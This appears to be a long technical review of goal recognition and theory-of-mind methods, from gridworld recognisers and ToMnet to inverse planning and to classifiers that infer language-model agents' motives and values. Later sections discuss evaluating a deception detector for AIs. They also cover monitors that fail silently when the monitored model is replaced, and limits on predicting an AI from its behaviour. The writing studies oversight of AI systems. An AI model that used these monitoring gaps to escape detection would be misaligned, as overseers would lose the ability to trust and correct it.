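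Removing the neighbouring steps from the first stage lowered the web score to 0.711, the largest drop from any single change. Leaving the training instructions uncorrected lowered precision from 0.814 to 0.756 but raised recall slightly. The first-stage summaries lose 16% of the true facts, and the second stage drops 18% of the remainder, so about 69% survive.

The score of 0.752 and the human figure of 80% measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that the small model is almost as good as people. Suppose the true intent is to book a flight to Los Angeles on Friday, and the model leaves out Friday. Its answer has two of the three facts and no wrong ones, which gives an F1 score of 0.8, but Berkovitch and colleagues would count it as only a partial match. A fair comparison would score people's sentences by facts too. Cohen and colleagues also describe the 80% and 76% as agreement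 between people, but these figures measure agreement with the original instructions.

Inferring goals is harder in real use than in these tests. The people in the datasets each followed one instruction, usually for five to seven steps, and each web task stayed on a single site. Cohen and colleagues point out that people normally move between applications and change their goals along the way. *FC-MIR* (2025), a later paper presenting a method for phone screens, also notes that earlier trajectories mostly consist of single tasks.

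### What the observer has to be given

The methods differ in what they need before they can recognise a new goal.

| Method | Needed in advance | Needed for each new goal |
|---|---|---|
| GRAQL, DRACO | A simulator | A target state and a newly trained policy |
| GC-GRAML | A simulator and a policy trained on many goals | A target state |
| BG-GRAML | A simulator and agents trained on base goals | At least one example trajectory |
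| GRNet | Many solved problems | A combination of known facts |
| Landmark recogniser | A formal model of the domain | The goal in formal language |
| Language model with a list | Background knowledge and, in the planning test, a formal model | The goal as text |
| Google's two-stage method | Recorded sessions with written intents | Nothing |

Simulators are easy to obtain for grids and robot arms, but not for the behaviour of storks or shoppers. *GRAIL* (2026) learns from recorded demonstrations instead of a simulator, but still needs separate training for each goal. *Online Goal Recognition using Path Signature and Dynamic Time Warping* (2026) uses no training dataset and compares the observed path with reference paths.

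An example trajectory is often the easiest thing to provide, since someone only has to walk to the new exit once. However, it shows how one agent reached the goal, and the observed agent may have different habits. GRAML does not use the observed agent's earlier trajectories, unlike observers that learn from an agent's past episodes.

It is less clear how far background knowledge can replace a formal model. In the planning test, the language models received the same formal model as the landmark recogniser, so the results don't show whether they could have recognised goals without it. The screen experiments are better evidence, because those models had no description of how a travel website works and had to rely on background knowledge of what a departure date or a checkout button is for.

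All of these observers except Google's method still need the true goal to be on the list when the trajectory arrives. But GRAML's similarities do not have to add up to 1, so a low similarity to every example could suggest that a traveller is heading for an unlisted exit. Shamir and Mirsky did not test this, but they could use their existing environments to leave the true goal off the list and check how far the highest similarity falls.

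## Learned observers that model beliefs and desires

A traveller who prefers exit A will walk to exit B if she believes that A is closed. GRAML and the other goal recognisers could correctly identify B as her destination. But to infer what she prefers or predict where she will go tomorrow, an observer must also consider what she believes. Her earlier trips would help, because a sudden change of habit suggests that her beliefs have changed. Psychologists call the ability to explain behaviour by beliefs and desires "theory of mind".

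### ToMnet

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained a network called ToMnet to predict the behaviour of agents it had not met before. It has three parts. The character net turns each of an agent's past episodes τ_j into a vector and adds the vectors up:

e_char = Σ_j f(τ_j)

The mental state net combines this embedding with the current episode so far to produce a second embedding, e_mental. The prediction net uses both embeddings and the current state to predict the agent's next action, the object it will take and the squares it will visit. Training adjusts all three parts together to improve these predictions. ToMnet never receives an agent's reward function.

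In the goal experiment, agents moved around an 11 by 11 grid with random walls and four objects. Each agent had its own fixed rewards for the objects, with nearly all the reward on one of them, and planned its route perfectly. ToMnet was given an agent's behaviour in one grid and predicted what the agent would do in a new one. In a harder version, its input was only single moves, each from a different past episode, and its predictions improved with more moves. When Rabinowitz and colleagues limited the character embedding to two numbers, the embeddings of 100 agents formed groups by favourite object. The groups also appeared when ToMnet learned only to predict the next action.

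These agents differed only in their rewards, so the embedding had little else to represent. In another experiment, the agents had no goals and each picked its actions with its own fixed probabilities. The embedding sorted these agents by their most frequent action. ToMnet's embedding therefore contains whatever helps predict how one agent will differ from another, whether or not that is a goal.

ToMnet could also take effort into account. Rabinowitz and colleagues gave a fifth of the agents a high penalty for each move, so these agents usually took the nearest object. After seeing an agent go out of its way for an object, ToMnet predicted that it would seek the same object from anywhere in a new grid. After seeing an agent take the nearest object, its predictions were less certain, since the agent might have preferred that object or just chosen it because it was close.

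To test for false beliefs, the researchers used agents that saw only a window of five by five squares. Each agent had to reach a first target before taking its favourite object, and when it reached the target, the other objects sometimes swapped places. If the swap happened out of view, the agent went on as if nothing had moved. ToMnet saw the whole grid but correctly predicted that distant swaps would have little immediate effect on the agent's behaviour, even when its training had included no swaps. This prediction does not require a separate representation of beliefs, because a network could make it by learning that agents respond mainly to what is near them.

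The researchers then trained the agents to report their beliefs about where each object was, and trained ToMnet to predict those reports. They acknowledge that this version depends on access to the agents' beliefs, and that observers in the real world rarely have such access.

### Inverting a model of a planner

Inverse planning, the approach of Baker and colleagues, applies Bayes' rule to an explicit model of how agents choose actions, and the model can include beliefs as well as goals. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) infers a goal g and a sequence of beliefs b_t together:

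P(g, b | a) ∝ Σ_s P(g) P(s_0) P(b_0 | s_0) Π_t P(a_t | b_{t−1}, g) P(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_t) P(b_t | s_t)

The sum is over the possible sequences of states. The term P(a_t | b_{t−1}, g) makes the action depend on the state the agent believes it is in, which may differ from the real state s_{t−1}. Someone has to write a formula for every term.

Observers usually model actions with a Boltzmann policy, which assumes that the agent knows the value of each action but sometimes chooses a worse one by mistake. People also fail because they don't plan far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent in a maze with locked doors, three gems and keys that work only once. The agent wants the blue gem and uses its first key on a door that brings it closer, without realising that it needed to collect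 two other keys first, so it can no longer reach the gem. An observer that assumed good planning would count the wasted key as evidence that the agent doesn't want the blue gem.

Their model agent searches for a plan only until it has examined a random number of states. It then carries out the partial plan that leads to the last state it picked, which is likely to be a promising one if the search is not too random. During the search it picks the next state s to examine with probability

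P(s) ∝ exp(−[c(s) + h(s, g)] / γ)

where c(s) is the cost of getting to s, h(s, g) is a rough estimate of the remaining distance to the goal, and γ sets how random the search is. The agent follows its partial plan exactly and searches again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The randomness is thus in the planning, whereas a Boltzmann policy puts it in each action.

The observer's algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), keeps hypotheses that each pair a goal with a partial plan. When the agent takes a step, hypotheses that predicted that step gain weight. SIPS extends a plan only when the agent has reached the end of it, so it need not solve the whole maze for every goal in advance. In the example of the wasted key, SIPS concludes that the goal is the blue gem when the agent opens the first door, because a short-sighted plan for reaching that gem would include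 opening that door.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked eight people to judge the agent's goal at several points in ten trajectories, six of them inefficient or failed. SIPS's probabilities had a correlation of 0.89 with the people's average judgements, compared with 0.51 for Bayesian IRL with a Boltzmann policy. For example, when an agent turned back for a second key, people and SIPS revised their inferences about its goal, while Bayesian IRL treated the return partly as a random undoing of earlier steps.

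SIPS was not always more accurate than Bayesian IRL. Ordinary Bayesian IRL did no better than chance in the maze because it could not compute good policies for so many states, so the researchers also tested a version that received the test trajectories in advance. After a quarter of each trajectory, SIPS ranked the true gem first in 74% of cases, compared with 44% for this version. After three quarters, SIPS was still at 74% and this version had reached 80%. SIPS took 0.86 seconds per step on average, compared with 154 seconds for ordinary Bayesian IRL.

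The inefficient trajectories in that comparison came from the same kind of planner that SIPS assumes, which favours SIPS. A fairer test used trajectories from five people. After observing three quarters of each trajectory, SIPS identified the right gem out of three 79% of the time, and the right word out of five in a block-stacking task 73% of the time.

SIPS chooses from a finite list of goals. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) removes this limit for robot tasks by expressing goals as short computer programs, which can specify subgoals and their order.

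*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) compared the two approaches directly, using animations modelled on experiments with infants. In one, an agent jumps over a wall to reach an object, the wall disappears, and the observer has to judge whether jumping again would be surprising. An extended ToMnet did reasonably well on scenes like those in its training but generalised poorly to new layouts and new kinds of scene. An inverse planner with a built-in physics simulator generalised better. Its advantage came from knowledge the researchers supplied, which would be much harder to write down for a city street than for a few ramps and walls.

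### Beliefs and desires as separate outputs

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) combines a learned network with the explicit variables of inverse planning. It uses the belief-desire-intention model, which the philosopher Michael Bratman set out in 1987. A belief is what an agent takes to be true, a desire is what it wants, and an intention is what it has committed to doing. For example, a student who wants lunch and believes the canteen is closed may intend to go to the café.

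The data come from simulated pedestrians on a map with 24 places in six categories, such as food, study and exercise. All the places are open, but a pedestrian may wrongly believe that up to five of them are closed. For each trip, the simulator picks a category according to the pedestrian's preferences, then a place in that category that she believes is open, and sends her there by a nearly shortest route. The destination counts as her intention.

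The network has three encoders. One reads ten past trips by the same pedestrian, another reads five recent trips, and the third reads the current path so far. From the past trips the network estimates π̂, the pedestrian's preference for each of the 24 places. From the past and recent trips together it estimates b̂, the probability that she believes each place is open. If she often went to the canteen and has lately stopped, she may think it is closed. The goal prediction is

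P(goal) = softmax(MLP([π̂, b̂, z]))

where z is the embedding of the current path and MLP is a small network. The earlier trips can influence the prediction only through the 48 numbers in π̂ and b̂, which form a bottleneck.

The network is trained to predict the destination, the preferences and the beliefs, using the true values from the simulator. When it is tested, it receives only paths.

### Predicting the destination

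The training data contained 2,040 trips by 15 pedestrians. The table shows how often each observer's first choice was the true destination, in per cent. The first number in each cell is for new trips by the same pedestrians and the second is for 15 new pedestrians.

| Observer | Half the path | 90% of the path | Full path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 36.3, 36.1 | 58.5, 60.4 | 55.6, 56.9 |
| Same labels, no bottleneck | 31.5, 27.5 | 48.8, 46.0 | 47.9, 42.8 |
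| Past trips, no labels or bottleneck | 31.5, 28.8 | 47.2, 45.2 | 45.8, 43.3 |
| Current path only | 28.0, 26.5 | 51.5, 50.6 | 44.4, 45.7 |
| Inverse planning | 34.8, 40.4 | 67.7, 71.3 | 93.1, not reported |

The bottleneck model did better than the other networks, and its lead was larger for new pedestrians. Labels for beliefs and desires made little difference without the bottleneck. One explanation is that preferences and beliefs mean the same thing for every pedestrian, while an unrestricted network can rely on quirks of the 15 people it has seen.

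The bottleneck model's lead may not be reliable. The table averages three training runs, and a separate check with five runs and the same standard settings reversed the order, with the model without the bottleneck scoring 25% and the bottleneck model 20%. Both scores are low enough to suggest that the check also differed from the main test in some other way. Doering and colleagues therefore claim only that the bottleneck model is competitive and that its estimates can be edited.

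The inverse planner bases its initial estimate on how often the pedestrian visited each place on ten past trips, and assumes that each step tends to bring her closer to her destination. It does not represent beliefs. The paper treats it as an approximate upper limit on performance, although the bottleneck model did slightly better on familiar pedestrians when 40% to 60% of the path was visible. For new pedestrians, the inverse planner did better at the halfway point.

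Its huge lead on the full path is weak evidence that it can infer goals, because the pedestrian has already arrived. The networks average over all the points on a path, which reduces the influence of the last one, so all their scores in the table are lower on the full path than on 90% of it. A network that gave the last point more weight would probably close much of the gap.

### Editing desires and beliefs

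Because the goal prediction uses explicit estimates, a researcher can change one and see what happens to the prediction. This could answer questions such as where a student would go if she thought the library was closed.

Editing desires worked well. Halfway along each path, the researchers replaced the estimated preferences with preferences for a single category, such as food. The predicted probability of going somewhere in that category rose by 34 percentage points on average for familiar pedestrians. When they used a more realistic replacement, the average of the preferences estimated on trips for that category, the probability rose by about 15 points.

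Editing beliefs had a much smaller effect. The researchers marked the true destination as closed and the other places in its category as open. The predicted probability of the destination fell by 1.5 percentage points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 points for new ones. Because trips by the same person are not independent, the researchers also averaged the results for each pedestrian first, and the fall for familiar pedestrians was then no longer statistically significant. Simulated pedestrians never head for a place they believe is closed, so a perfect observer would have lowered the destination's probability to zero.

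The network generally makes little use of the belief estimate b̂. A version without it predicted destinations within one percentage point of the full model. Poor belief estimates could explain this, because a goal predictor trained on them would have learned to give them little weight.

The network's belief predictions are poor. It was right about 76% of the individual beliefs, but pedestrians believe that roughly 86% of the places are open, so always answering "open" would score higher. The F1 score for places believed closed is more informative. The network scored 0.39, compared with 0.24 for always answering "closed", so it has learned something. Doering and colleagues attribute the poor results to the rarity of false beliefs, and report that F1 rose to 0.52 in a simulation where 30% of beliefs were "closed". But always answering "closed" would score 0.46 there, so most of the rise comes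 from the higher baseline.

Five recent trips may provide too little evidence. Suppose a student normally ends one trip in five at a particular café. Even if she knows it is open, the probability that she skips it on all five trips is 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. If the prior probability that she thinks it is closed is 0.14, five trips without a visit raise that probability to only about 0.33. Trips to other cafés would add some evidence, but trips to study or exercise would add none about her beliefs about lunch.

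In a stricter test, the researchers made the same edit to the simulated pedestrian, let her choose a new destination, and checked whether the edited network's top prediction matched her choice. In the simulation with more false beliefs, they matched after about 20% of the edits to desires and 7% of the edits to beliefs, compared with 4% for picking one of the 24 places at random. A network can therefore respond to an edit in the right direction and still predict the person's choice poorly.

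### Where the labels would come from

The simulator supplied each pedestrian's true preferences and beliefs for training. No recording of real people contains them, a difficulty that Rabinowitz and colleagues also acknowledged. Doering and colleagues suggest substitutes. A person's usual destinations could stand in for desires. Beliefs are harder, but if someone changes route only after a closure is announced, that suggests they have heard about it. Researchers would still have to check that the substitute measures a belief and not, for example, a dislike of crowds.

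The observer could also look for situations in which beliefs affect behaviour more. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) proposes choosing environments by how much an agent's actions there should reveal about its hidden cognitive parameters. For the student, this might mean recording more trips at lunchtime.

*HiVAE* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026), an earlier model from the same group as the bottleneck model, was trained without labels for mental states. It has three layers of hidden variables, named after beliefs, desires and intentions, and was trained to predict destinations on a campus map with 3,185 points. Its error was far lower than that of ToMnet or an inverse planner. But, as the paper acknowledges, nothing in the training connects the layers to the mental states they are named after. The simulated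 pedestrians differed in their preferences and always took the shortest path, so there were no false beliefs for the "belief" layer to represent.

The error is puzzlingly low even early in the path. On a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible), it was 0.104 after a quarter of the path and 0.102 near the end. The first quarter of a shortest path usually fits many destinations, so the model may have had some other clue to where the pedestrian was going.

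### Knowing who acted

Recognising the agent behind a trajectory does not require any labels for mental states. Kang and Narasimhan (2026), in *Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior*, assume that each episode comes from one fixed policy and look for an embedding of that policy. A shared network f predicts the action from the state and an embedding z. For a new episode, the network stays fixed and the algorithm searches for the z that best explains the recorded actions. For continuous actions, this means roughly minimising

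Σ_t ‖a_t − f(s_t; z)‖² + λ‖z‖²

where λ discourages large values of z. The embedding has to describe how the agent responds to each state. An embedding that only summarised which states the agent visited could identify a racing driver by the track, and would fail when the driver moved to another one.

The researchers trained the model without identity labels and then tested whether a linear classifier could identify the policy from z. For a simulated hopping robot, tested on states unlike those in training, accuracy was 100% on the longest recordings, compared with 76% for the best alternative. For 21 Formula 1 drivers in unfamiliar racing conditions, accuracy was 19%, compared with 15% for the best alternative and 5% for guessing. In chess, the method identified players less accurately than a standard encoder that reads the past moves.

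The real-world labels in these tests identify the chess player, the driver or the person demonstrating a task to a robot, not their goals. The 21 drivers presumably all want to finish as high as possible, so an embedding that separates them describes how they drive. Kang and Narasimhan also found that the track is easier to identify from their Formula 1 embeddings than the driver is.

One person can also have many goals. In ToMnet's first goal experiment, each agent almost always wanted the same object, so knowing which agent it was was nearly enough to know its goal. The simulated pedestrians want different things on different trips, so guessing the place a pedestrian visited most often on ten earlier trips gives the right destination only 12% of the time.

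## Language-model agents: how far actions reveal motives and values

Researchers can prompt a language model to play a character, record its actions and test whether an observer can identify the character. Starace and Soule (2025) did this in *Behavioral Inference at Scale* with Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. They gave each agent one of four motivations, which are close to what other methods call goals, and one of nine value systems, which were meant to govern how it treated others in the process. The combinations gave 36 profiles.

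### A dungeon with 36 characters

The agents had to find the exit of a text-based dungeon with 100 rooms. Their value systems came from the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons, which classifies characters as good, neutral or evil, and as lawful, neutral or chaotic. True Neutral characters are neutral on both scales. The agents' motivations were wealth, safety, speed and wanderlust, a wish to explore as much as possible.

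Encounters tested the agents' values. In one, an officer offered the agent power over other travellers if it helped him exploit them. Objects tested the agents' motivations. For example, a golden idol would attract an agent that wanted wealth, but its weight would slow an agent that wanted speed. In the final version of the dungeon, 81% of the rooms held an encounter and 15% an object, and the agents made about 75 decisions per episode. Before each decision, the agent also asked a question about the room but received no answer.

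After filtering, 10,338 episodes remained. Starace and Soule trained one classifier to recognise motivations and another for value systems, and tested both on 1,559 held-out episodes. The classifiers received the text of the room, the encounter, the action and the agent's question, along with its position and counts of its earlier actions. They identified the motivation 98% to 100% of the time and the value system 34.0% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. Because the motivation was almost always right, accuracy for the whole profile was also 34.0%.

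### Measuring what the predictions recover

Accuracy is hard to compare between a question with four possible answers and one with nine. Starace and Soule therefore also calculated the mutual information between the true label Y and the prediction Ŷ:

I(Y; Ŷ) = H(Y) − H(Y | Ŷ)

H(Y) is the entropy of the label, which measures an observer's uncertainty about it before seeing the prediction. H(Y | Ŷ) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Four equally likely motivations have an entropy of log₂ 4 = 2 bits, equivalent to two yes-or-no questions, and nine equally likely value systems have an entropy of log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. The predictions provided 1.95 bits of information about the motivation, roughly 97% of its entropy, and 0.52 bits about the value system, roughly 16% of its entropy.

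Some of the 0.52 bits come from the pattern of the classifier's errors. A classifier that was right 34% of the time but spread its errors evenly over the other eight value systems would provide only 0.27 bits. The real classifier's errors were less evenly spread, so its wrong predictions also helped narrow down the value system.

The 0.52 bits are also only a lower limit on what the episodes reveal. The calculation uses the classifier's single best guess, so it leaves out any information the classifier failed to find or discarded when it chose one label.

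### The neutral zone

The table shows how often the classifier identified each value system, in per cent.

| | Good | Neutral | Evil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful | 35.9 | 23.2 | 41.6 |
| Neutral | 25.6 | 33.9 | 28.0 |
| Chaotic | 30.0 | 28.1 | 59.4 |

Many of the errors involved True Neutral. The classifier chose it for 16% of the episodes, although it was correct for only 11%, and just 23% of these predictions were right. It gave this label to about a fifth of the Lawful Neutral and Chaotic Neutral episodes, and to slightly smaller shares of the Neutral Good and Chaotic Good ones. Starace and Soule call this region of confusion the neutral zone. They argue that an agent can have many reasons for an act of kindness. It might help a stranger out of compassion, because a rule requires it, or to keep a balance between two sides. Betrayal and theft have fewer possible explanations, they argue,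 which makes evil characters easier to recognise.

The table supports this only in part. Lawful Evil and Chaotic Evil have the highest scores, but Neutral Evil was harder to identify than Lawful Good or Chaotic Good. Another possible reason for the high scores is that Llama, whose safety training discourages harmful behaviour, plays villains in a peculiar way that the classifier learned to recognise. Starace and Soule give several arguments against this explanation but accept that they have not ruled it out.

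A whole episode can reveal an agent's values even when each action is ambiguous. Suppose good agents help in 80% of encounters and neutral agents in 70%. Each act of help is very weak evidence, but over 75 encounters an observer who knew these two rates would typically reach odds of about 7 to 1 in favour of the agent's true type. The neutral zone would be a real limit only if the value systems produced almost the same behaviour at almost the same rates.

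### Limits of the classifier and limits of the data

Starace and Soule first tried LSTMs, the recurrent networks that GRAML also uses, which identified the value system 19% to 24% of the time. The 34.0% result came from a transformer, a network that can compare any two steps of the episode directly.

The LSTMs probably missed information in the data. When the share of rooms with encounters rose from 30% to 81%, their accuracy rose only from 19.2% to 23.0%, and adding the agents' questions made no further difference. Naive Bayes, a much simpler method, had reached 24.4% in an early version of the dungeon, using only summary statistics from episodes of about eight decisions.

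The transformer's architecture may not be the reason it won. Tuning raised its score from 28.4% with the original settings to 34.0%, and that 5.6-point gain was more than half of its lead over the best LSTMs. An earlier transformer identified the full profile only 21.5% of the time, compared with 25.0% for the best LSTM.

More data might help too. The dataset's 1.2 million "sequences" are single steps, and the classifiers learned from 7,232 episodes, or about 800 for each value system. Comparing classifiers trained on a quarter, half and all of the episodes would show whether accuracy was still rising.

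The data also limit what can be inferred about an agent's values. The designers scored each action by how well it suited each value system, and neighbouring value systems could receive identical scores for the same encounter. In those cases, an observer could not tell the value systems apart even if the agent followed the design perfectly. Starace and Soule acknowledge that their experiments cannot distinguish information that the classifier missed from information that the data never contained.

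A different experiment could show whether the data or the classifier limits accuracy. Llama's weights are public, so researchers could replay each episode under each of the nine value systems and calculate how probable the recorded questions and actions were. Bayes' rule would then give the probability of each value system. This is inverse planning with an exact model of the agent and, apart from a small correction for the filtering, no classifier could do better on average. If this method also scored about 34%, the data would be the limit. A score of 80% would mean the classifier was missing information in the data.

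### Assigned characters and behaviour from other models

Even an ideal observer would only recover the profile in the prompt, which may not describe anything the agent wants or values. The agents did not always follow their profiles, and Starace and Soule kept any episode in which the agent earned at least 70% of the points available for acting in character. In one encounter, a prison warden offered a Chaotic Evil agent power over helpless prisoners, but the agent reported the abuse to the authorities, an action that scored 0.9 out of 1. Such protective choices are widespread in the data, and Starace and Soule attribute them to Llama's safety training. It would be sensible to infer from the agent's report that it was not evil, but this would be wrong according to the label.

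The prompts also described motivations much more concretely than values. The wealth prompt included the line "If it has value, you must have it", while the prompts for values referred the agent to definitions in the game's handbook. The designers also wrote the objects to suit particular motivations. The difference between 98% and 34% therefore depends partly on how directly the prompts specified what to do, and is not a general measure of how much easier goals are to infer than values.

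Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) discuss a similar problem in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a test scenario in which it was a secret service agent and the president asked about a security breach. Gemini assured the president that everything was secure, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as a novelist would, so it may have been writing fiction rather than trying to mislead anyone.

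Smith and colleagues argue that goals are harder to attribute to language models than to animals. An observer can usually assume that an animal is trying to feed, flee, fight or mate, and can then infer its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, the observer knows neither the goals nor the beliefs in advance, and a change of prompt can alter both. In conversation, a model also does little besides talk, so the observer can't check its words against its actions. For this reason, Smith and colleagues suggest that tool-using agents may be easier to study.

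Starace and Soule also tested their trained classifiers on episodes in which other language models played the same 36 profiles. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

| Model playing the profiles | Value system | Motivation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 34.0 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B | 21.5 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.4 | 59 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 11.4 | 64 |

The classifiers still recognised wealth at least 98% of the time, but safety at most 21%. They labelled 99% of the episodes by Llama 3.3-70B as Lawful Good. For Mistral, accuracy on value systems was nearly double the chance level over 1,080 episodes, so some of what the classifier had learned carried over, although Starace and Soule describe this accuracy as falling to chance for all three models.

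Another language model, which did not know which model had played each episode, rated Llama 3.3-70B among the best at staying in character. But Llama 3.3-70B's questions averaged about 40 words, compared with 14 for Llama 3.1-8B, so the classifiers had probably learned something about how the smaller model writes. Because nobody retrained the classifiers for the new models, the low scores do not show that those models' profiles are harder to infer, only that a monitor trained on one model can fail when a developer replaces that model with another. The monitor's output may give no sign of the failure.

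### Different world models behind the same behaviour

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that an observer with a perfect classifier and unlimited episodes could still fail to predict an agent in a new situation. The paper avoids the ambiguity of reward functions, which the stork model illustrated, by assuming that the observer can see what the agent is trying to maximise. The observer still does not know the agent's world model, meaning its beliefs about what causes what.

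In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. There are five equally common types of patient, but neither the AI nor the observer can see which type a patient is. A variable Z is 1 if the patient's blood pressure is at one level and 0 if it is at another.

| Type | Z | After treatment 0 | After treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | ill | well |
| 2 | 0 | ill | well |
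| 3 | 0 | well | ill |
| 4 | 1 | well | well |
| 5 | 0 | ill | ill |

Treatment 1 works for three types and treatment 0 for two, so the AI chooses treatment 1. Doctors then want to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which sets Z to 1 for everyone. Types 1 and 4 are unaffected because their blood pressure was already at that level. Types 2, 3 and 5 were never at that level in training, so the data don't show how they would respond.

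Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that both fit the training data perfectly. In one, treatment 1 would work for 80% of the patients on the second drug and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, treatment 1 would work for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. Two AIs, each with one of these models, would have behaved identically in training but would now make opposite choices.

The data narrow the possibilities. Among types 1 and 4, treatment 1 works for one more type than treatment 0 does, which gives it an advantage of 1/5 = 0.2. The other three types could add anything from −0.6 to 0.6. The total advantage of treatment 1 is therefore between −0.4 and 0.8, and that of treatment 0 is between −0.8 and 0.4. Both lower bounds are negative, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

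The general result says when an observer can rule out a decision d\*. If the AI has no other information about the patient, the observer can do so exactly when some other decision d satisfies

E_d[Y | z] P_d(z) > E_{d\*}[Y | z] P_{d\*}(z) + 1 − P_{d\*}(z)

Y is the outcome the agent wants to maximise, on a scale from 0 to 1, and P_d(z) is the probability that, in training, Z already had the value z it will now be given. The left side is the worst possible result for d, in which it fails for everyone whose Z has to change. The right side is the best possible result for d\*, in which it works for all of them. In the example, the worst case for treatment 1 is 0.4 and the best case for treatment 0 is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the condition fails. If Z had naturally been 1 for more than two thirds of patients, with the same success rates among them, the observer could have ruled out treatment 0.

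The theorem rests on several assumptions.

- The agent behaves as if it had a causal model, in which each variable depends on other variables and on hidden factors.
- The model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the training environment. Bellot and colleagues call this grounding.
- The agent chooses whatever its model predicts will have the best average outcome.
- The observer can see the outcome that the agent is maximising.
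- The observer's data cover every decision, which excludes an agent that always acts the same way in the same situation.
- The agent and the observer know exactly what will change in the new environment.

Relaxing an assumption usually makes prediction harder. If the AI's model may differ slightly from the true probabilities (by up to 0.1 in total variation distance), the lower bounds fall to −0.55 and −0.88. If the AI knows that something about blood pressure has changed but not what, both bounds fall to −1 and its past behaviour gives no information about its choice. Observing the agent in more environments helps, much as a second environment helped Cao and colleagues identify a reward function.

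These bounds treat every model that fits the data alike, including contrived ones. An observer who has reason to think some models are more likely than others could still make a useful prediction. For instance, if most medical AIs learned simple models in which blood pressure has the same effect on everyone, the observer could give those models more weight. The prediction would depend on that prior knowledge as well as the agent's behaviour.

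### Whether goal-directedness can be measured

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measurement of goal-directedness can be objective. They mainly criticize a measure that MacDermott and colleagues proposed in 2024. By this measure, a mouse in a maze is directed toward cheese to the extent that we can predict its turns by assuming it is trying to get the cheese.

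One difficulty is deciding how finely to describe the goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it may want to eat now or to keep the cheese from another mouse. Each description can be split further, and all of them predict the same run through the maze. Other agents add to the difficulty. If two mice compete for the cheese, one may move away from it as a bluff, so an observer has to consider what each mouse thinks the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out.

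Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside an agent would help identify its goals. Two systems can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, and part of a goal may lie outside the agent. A mouse might find cheese reliably while representing only "something yellow". As a demonstration, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. Another classifier, given the networks' weights, did no better than chance at identifying which task each had learned.

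That experiment is weak evidence about goals in general. Networks can implement the same function with different weights, and a classifier given only the weights may not detect that the function is the same. Each network's responses to a few well-chosen inputs would probably have revealed its task.

The argument about descriptions is stronger, but it affects some questions more than others. An experimenter can test whether the mouse wants cheese in particular or just food by replacing the cheese with another food and seeing whether the mouse still comes. No experiment can separate all possible descriptions, so any measurement is relative to a list of candidate goals and a set of situations. Goal recognisers already use such lists, and two observers who agree on the list and the situations can check which goal better predicts what the agent does. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures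 may be useful in practice if researchers state their assumptions. They would prefer to study agents in realistic simulations with other agents, and to look at features such as persistence without trying to name a goal.

### Decoding maps and plans from a model's internal states

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches that Rajcic and Søgaard criticise. They look inside the agent because a wrong turn could mean either that it is not pursuing the goal or that it is pursuing the goal with a mistaken picture of the maze.

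The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, the small model that did well as an observer in the planning test by Gusmão and colleagues. It moved one square at a time through 300 grids, which ranged in size from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and in layout from open rooms to mazes. The prompt contained the whole grid as text and an instruction to reach the square marked G in as few steps as possible.

On the smallest grids, 97.3% of the agent's moves were on a shortest path, compared with 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its few wasted moves were toward the key. An observer who considered the key a possible goal would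 sometimes have inferred that the agent wanted it, which is wrong if the prompt defines the agent's goal.

Arghal and colleagues then tried to decode how the agent represented the grid. Each layer of a language model represents each piece of text as a long vector of numbers, called activations. The researchers recorded activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason. They then trained a small neural network, called a probe, to predict what was in a square from the activations and the square's coordinates. Running the probe on every square produces a map of its predictions.

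The maps were about 70% to 75% accurate, depending on grid size. On the 11 by 11 grids, the neural network reached 75.7% and a linear probe only 39.1%, so the information is not in a simple form. The maps were imprecise about walls but placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, even on the largest grids. Some of the accuracy may come from the outer wall, which is in the same place in every grid of the same size. A probe given only the coordinates and grid size would show how much.

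Arghal and colleagues next worked out the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the agent's moves. On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of its mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. The researchers take this as evidence that many mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness.

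However, the agent's moves fit the real grid better than the decoded maps, at 86.9% on average. When a move did not fit the decoded map, it was usually right for the real grid (87% of the time on the smallest grids and 61% on the largest). Many of the errors in the maps therefore probably come from the probe. A map with random errors would also make some wrong moves look sensible, since a wrong move is often correct for a goal one or two squares away. Randomly shifting the agent and the goal by the same distances as the probe's errors would show how much of the 57.9% to expect by chance.

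The fit improved when the probe gave several likely positions for the agent and the goal. With three, five or ten candidates, the maps accounted for more of the agent's moves than the real grid did. But as the number of candidates grows, almost any move is optimal for at least one of them, so this comparison favours the maps.

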